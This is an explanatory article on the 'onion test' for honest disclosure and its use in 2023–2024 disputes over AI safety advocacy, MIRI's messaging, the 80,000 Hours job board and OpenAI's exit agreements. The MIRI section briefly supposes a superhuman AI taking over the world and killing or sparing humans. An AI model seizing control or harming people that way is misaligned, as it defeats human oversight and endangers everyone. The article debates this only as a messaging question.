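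LessWrong's moderators curated the post, picking it out for readers' attention. In the curation notice, the writer praised people for thinking about how not to mislead. The writer considered this important for cooperation and for keeping one's own beliefs straight, since an easy way to lie to others is to lie to yourself first.

The post also did well in the site's annual review, in which users look back at the previous year's posts. Of the 5,330 posts from 2022, 168 reached the final vote, and *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranks the onion test 47th, just inside the 50 that the site features. One reviewer called it "a pretty good principle" and often referred to it when thinking about integrity.

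The reviewer with the dinner example liked the post but did not want it in the Best of 2022 collection, worrying that its readers would think the idea more settled than it was. Too few people had read the post to know what you meant if you said you followed the onion test.

This reviewer was still interested in the idea of people declaring that they follow the onion test, and compared it with Crocker's Rules, named after Lee Daniel Crocker. Someone who declares Crocker's Rules tells other people not to bother softening their criticism. They take responsibility for their own hurt feelings, but gain no right to be rude to anyone else. Declaring the onion test would also be voluntary, but harder to check. You can find out whether someone means Crocker's Rules by being blunt with them, but it may take years to learn whether someone's outer layer was misleading.

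A declaration would best answer the objection about cynicism, because someone who has promised to warn you about the types of things they hide can't later say that you should have expected the worst. A declaration would help with the unclear standard only if the speaker also said which standard they meant, since the name "onion test" is used for both wordings. It would do little to help the wealthy friend, because the listener would still wonder why this person keeps quiet about money.

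The test might also win people more trust than they deserve. In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues describe research by Huppert and colleagues (2023), which found that observers were more willing to trust and vote for someone who said it is never okay to lie than someone who said it sometimes is, even when both of them lied. Critch's "I've never told a lie" is an absolute statement like the first. A more nuanced statement, such as "I hide things, but I try to warn you what sort of things they are", may win less trust from strangers even if the speaker keeps to it.

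The gay man in the hostile country should probably not say he follows the onion test. If he did, he would owe his neighbours a warning that he keeps some things private, and if he gave one only about his love life, they might well guess that he is gay.

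## How has the test been used to judge organisations working on AI?

In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which accused much of the AI safety community of lying to the public. That community consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who want to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. According to Leahy and Alfour, many of them privately thought a saner world would already have stopped progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Leahy and Alfour said many also saw more than a 10% chance that everyone would die if progress continued, yet publicly endorsed responsible scaling policies.

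A company with a responsible scaling policy promises to test its models for dangerous abilities as they become more powerful, and to hold back if its safeguards aren't good enough for what it finds. It can keep building as long as those safeguards are adequate. Leahy and Alfour wanted a halt, but people kept telling them that this was a minority view because most of the safety community saw an acceptable way to continue.

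### Backing a policy you think is second best

Leahy and Alfour count it as lying to hide your beliefs in a way that predictably leads people to believe false things, whatever your intentions. A popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that most people would call this misleading, or at most a lie by omission. The reply also defended advocating a second-best policy. It argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass isn't being dishonest, unless they hide their preference for $20 elsewhere.

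A comment of 24 October linked the dispute to Messinger and Critch's post, and the onion test helps here. Few people would be shocked to learn that a campaigner for $15 would like $20, since campaigners often ask for less than they want. Listeners would be more surprised to learn that someone who calls a scaling policy a sensible way forward believes all such work should stop. That speaker could pass the test by adding, "I'd rather we stopped, but I don't think governments will agree to that." Adding this would also address Leahy and Alfour's complaint about seeming to be alone, and the speaker could still campaign for the weaker policy.

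Leahy and Alfour attributed "the loudest silence" to Paul Christiano, a researcher associated with the policies. Christiano replied under *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views on the dangers of AI or the advantages of going more slowly. He said he often pointed out that better coordination would lower the risk of catastrophe. If so, he was already giving the kind of warning the test calls for, and the accusation was unfair to him, though perhaps not to others.

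### Mentioning extinction briefly in Washington

The accusation led Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Olivia Jimenez, who had worked at Conjecture before moving to Washington, to discuss how open people in AI policy should be. They published the conversation in November 2023 as *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*.

Jimenez had once largely agreed with Leahy and Alfour, but had grown more sympathetic to people working with government. She had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they raised existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The ideas also take a long time to explain. She was therefore tempted to mention her main worry briefly, then talk about something closer to what officials already believed, such as terrorists misusing AI or the cyberattacks it might make possible within a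 few years.

A commenter on the dialogue suggested the onion test as a standard for these meetings. In the commenter's version, you don't have to emphasise your strange beliefs, but if the other person "became aware of everything you think, they would not be surprised."

This is stricter than the original, which asks only that people not be shocked by the *types* of information you hid. Suppose an adviser spends 28 minutes of a half-hour meeting with an official on bioweapons and two on extinction. A year later, the official learns that the adviser thinks extinction is more likely than not. The adviser arguably passed the original test by naming the type of worry, but fails the commenter's version because the official had no idea how large the worry was.

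Jimenez described something similar as a missing mood. A typical statement about AI says that it has immense potential and risks, and that governments should balance innovation and safety. She wouldn't call this lying, but it doesn't sound like it comes from someone who thinks we might all die. Listeners judge how worried a speaker is partly by tone and by how long the speaker spends on a subject, so a signpost with the right words can still give them the wrong impression.

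The commenter's practical advice was milder than the rule's wording. When meeting a potential ally, the commenter would mostly discuss points of agreement, while making clear that there were also disagreements the other person could ask about. That is an ordinary signpost, and probably as much as anyone can manage in half an hour, since no adviser could prepare an official for everything the adviser thinks.

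Habryka was more bothered by people hiding whom they knew than by people finding extinction hard to explain. He had often heard of people in Washington recruiting people from effective altruism, or others worried about extinction, into important posts while asking them to play down their connections. Jimenez had experienced this herself outside Washington, where a few people in AI governance told her they would downplay their friendship with her if anyone asked how they knew each other, and wanted her to do the same. If she answered honestly, she would seem to be letting them down.

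He thought such secrecy had become much harder to justify since the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. Habryka feared that officials would one day discover how much influence this close-knit group had and, unable to tell who belonged to it, become paranoid about all of it. Critch's worry about what else someone is hiding would then extend to everyone in the network, including members who had hidden nothing.

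Habryka did allow some concealment. He would help people hide that they were gay, or that they opposed a dictatorship, because he would seriously expect others to do something unreasonable if they knew. Having considered other people's concerns and decided they were mistaken wasn't enough to justify concealment. His exception therefore covers the gay man in the hostile country but not a policy adviser with an unpopular social circle.

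Commenters disagreed about how much honesty people in Washington expect. One who had spent time there found it fairly common for people to withhold information strategically or intentionally present a misleading frame. Another guessed that people in policy already assume their opponents act in bad faith, so there is little trust to lose. A third had heard Habryka say that people there expect politicians to announce policies they never carry out, but that misrepresenting your affiliations breaks a real norm. If that is right, an adviser might pass the test there without volunteering every motive, but would fail it by concealing a network of friends.

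Two Politico articles had already revealed some of the network, arguing that effective altruists held a lot of unaccountable power in Washington. Jimenez was glad the articles had come out, although she wished people had disclosed the connections themselves. She thought the articles had so far done very little to block anyone's work. That is one person's early impression, but it suggests that some of the secrecy had brought little benefit.

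### Saying that AI will kill everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, chose to be blunt. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* announced that the institute wanted major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. MIRI's communications manager wrote that many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version, whereas MIRI was "simply telling the truth as we know it." MIRI's central message was that AI more intelligent than humans would kill everyone if its goals conflicted with ours.

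At the end of May 2024, a commenter questioned the word "everyone". The commenter thought an AI that took over the world might well leave many people alive, because it cared about them slightly or because sparing them would take almost no resources. The commenter also doubted that MIRI's leaders were committed to the claim, since they had discussed exceptions elsewhere, such as an AI that kills all humans but keeps scans of some of their brains to sell to aliens.

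MIRI could leave out the brain scans, say that AI would kill us all, and still meet the standard the commenter called "onion honesty". Someone who later learned about this possibility would find it bizarre, but would hardly feel that MIRI had misled them about the danger. It would be different if MIRI privately expected people to go on living decent lives under an AI's control. Someone at MIRI agreed that this was the important question, and didn't think its staff would be comfortable with the slogan if they thought a few people would probably stay biologically alive.

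Another participant was less forgiving when the communications manager said that discussing the stranger scenarios wasn't a useful way to spend "weirdness points". This participant replied that MIRI had just claimed to ignore advice about saving such points, and that a "straight shooter" doesn't withhold information because they don't trust an audience to reason about it.

One commenter in the exchange also objected to the test itself. They thought passing it was better than failing it, but that the standard should be "intent to inform". A clever arguer can select evidence for one conclusion and still pass the onion test, provided they say nothing false and leave out nothing the audience would be surprised to find missing. But the reasons they give are not the reasons they believe the conclusion.

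The objection holds for a lawyer in court, because everyone knows that a lawyer argues for one side. It is weaker for MIRI, which advertises its candour and has a reputation for bluntness, so people expect it to give the whole picture. MIRI can therefore leave out less than an ordinary lobbyist before it misleads people, which makes the onion test harder for it to pass.

### Does listing a job endorse the employer?

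The longest dispute was about a few lines of text on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that helps people find work that does a lot of good. The board carried the slogan "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career," and in July 2024 it was advertising jobs at OpenAI.

In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024), Raemon (the username of Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong) asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. He complained that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to the team working on the safety of superhuman AI, provided nowhere near that much, and disbanded the team when one of its leaders left. OpenAI had also used agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need to understand what they were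 getting into and be able to resist pressure, and a job board doesn't select for either.

Conor Barnes, who ran the board, had also lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise safety. But he said the board listed roles in which someone could help with an important problem or build the skills to do so, and did not endorse organisations. Since the recent news about OpenAI, it had listed only jobs in information security and direct safety work there. Barnes argued that security staff could do good work even at a reckless company, because the company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models and a theft would be bad for the world.

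This distinction between a job and an employer is reasonable, but readers might not notice it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism community, pointed out that 80,000 Hours was known for helping people do good and basically did endorse many of the organisations on its job board, so readers would naturally assume it endorsed the others. He sympathised with the feeling of "but we explained all of this clearly!", but thought that when people predictably misunderstand you, it is partly your fault. He said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than 10% of the board's visitors saw a listing as some kind of endorsement, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

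Cotton-Barratt suggested splitting the job board into one section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind and another for any job that might do good. Habryka at first disliked treating readers as unsophisticated. He wanted 80,000 Hours to list whatever jobs it thought best and to say harsh things about the employers where necessary. Cotton-Barratt replied that casual readers would form an impression from a quick look, and Habryka agreed. He liked the idea of different sections and cited the onion test, saying he wanted things to be "true at an intuitive glance as well as on closer reading".

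Unusually, Habryka was applying the test to a page that anyone could read in full. Its inner layer was the career guide, which 80,000 Hours linked to openly. But most visitors would never open the guide, so a misleading first impression would last. Any warning in it would do little for the people who most needed it, because only readers who were already suspicious would find it.

Another commenter, Rebecca, came close to applying the original wording without naming the test. She wrote that someone who took a safety job based on the listing "would be very surprised" to learn that people in similar roles had been unable to do their work because of internal politics and broken promises about computing power.

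### What should the warning say?

At the start of the dispute, the board called OpenAI "a leading AI research and product company" with teams working on safety-related subjects. It linked to an article about working at such companies and said OpenAI was the subject of news stories "relating to their safety work". Peter Barnett found this misleading because a reader might suppose the news was good, when many safety staff had recently left.

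Cotton-Barratt drafted a replacement, aiming to be courteous without hiding anything relevant. He began with OpenAI's stated interest in safety, then wrote that some people leaving the company doubted it was on track to handle AGI safely, and that it had put inappropriate pressure on them to sign non-disparagement agreements. Habryka found the draft somewhat Orwellian. In his own version, he wrote that OpenAI was causing substantial harm and compared working there to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of making its products less harmful. He would also have told readers not to take any job at OpenAI outside safety and computer security.

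Cotton-Barratt kept the tobacco comparison in his next draft, but added that it was uncertain whether slowing AI down would be good. Rohin Shah then noticed that the new paragraph would apply equally well to OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Cotton-Barratt said he would also keep the specific complaints about OpenAI. Without them, readers would have learned a lot about the arguments over AI but not why people were warning them against working at OpenAI in particular.

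Barnes changed the board's wording on 5 July, and announced further changes on 8 August.

| | Before 5 July 2024 | From 5 July | By 8 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is | "leading" | "leading" | "frontier" |
| 80,000 Hours | doesn't explain its listings | "recommends" specific jobs, not necessarily others | "posts" specific jobs, doesn't necessarily recommend others |
| The linked article covers | "considerations" | "considerations" | "concerns about doing harm" |
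| Recent trouble | "news stories" about safety work | not mentioned | "concerns around OpenAI's HR practices" |

The July wording corrected the impression that 80,000 Hours would be happy to see people take any job at OpenAI. But it dropped the reference to the news, so for about a month the description didn't indicate that anything had gone wrong at the company. On 24 July a reader, Linda Linsefors, said she couldn't find the disclaimer, and that it should be obvious to anyone skimming the page.

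The August wording was better, and Raemon agreed. Barnes had kept it short so that people would notice it and follow the links. But "HR practices", though the right general subject, is far too mild a description, because it suggests slow promotions or a badly handled complaint. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the most important thing to tell a friend considering OpenAI was that it had been willing to threaten millions of dollars of stock it had already paid people. Someone who had read only about "HR practices" might well be shocked by that.

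A commenter named Elizabeth doubted that any disclaimer would work. A careful reader might reason that a job must be exceptionally good for 80,000 Hours to list it despite such a warning. She also questioned whether the listing was needed, since anyone likely to do good safety work at the world's best-known AI company had surely heard of it already. If she was right, removing the safety jobs would have prevented the misunderstanding with little downside. She admitted that the argument is weaker for information security, because a good security engineer might never have thought of applying there.

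### OpenAI's agreements with departing staff

Habryka used the test to judge the job board, but it applies more directly to OpenAI's agreements. People in Raemon's discussion said these agreements barred former staff from criticising the company or revealing the agreements. OpenAI pressured people to sign by threatening to take away stock they had already earned.

An ordinary confidentiality agreement would pass the test, because people expect a technology company to have trade secrets. Even a ban on criticism could pass if former employees were free to mention it, since outsiders would then know not to read anything into their silence. OpenAI's terms barred former employees from mentioning the ban, so when people left and said nothing bad about the company, outsiders could conclude that they had nothing bad to say. Raemon guessed that most of an earlier group of safety researchers had left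 under such terms, which would make their silence weak evidence in OpenAI's favour.

The agreements also failed the test for OpenAI's own staff. Jeff Kaufman, who defended listing some of the jobs, noted that employees had not known about this treatment when they joined. Although they had reached an inner layer by working there, they discovered another when they left. Most of the blame belongs to the company, which wrote the terms. Former employees who kept quiet also left outsiders with a false impression, but speaking up would have meant risking a great deal of money.

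By mid-August 2024, Nanda believed that OpenAI had mostly released people from the agreements and the accompanying threats. Barnes had written a few days earlier that it was unclear whether the agreements had been cancelled. As long as outsiders couldn't tell who was free to speak, they couldn't know what a former employee's silence meant.
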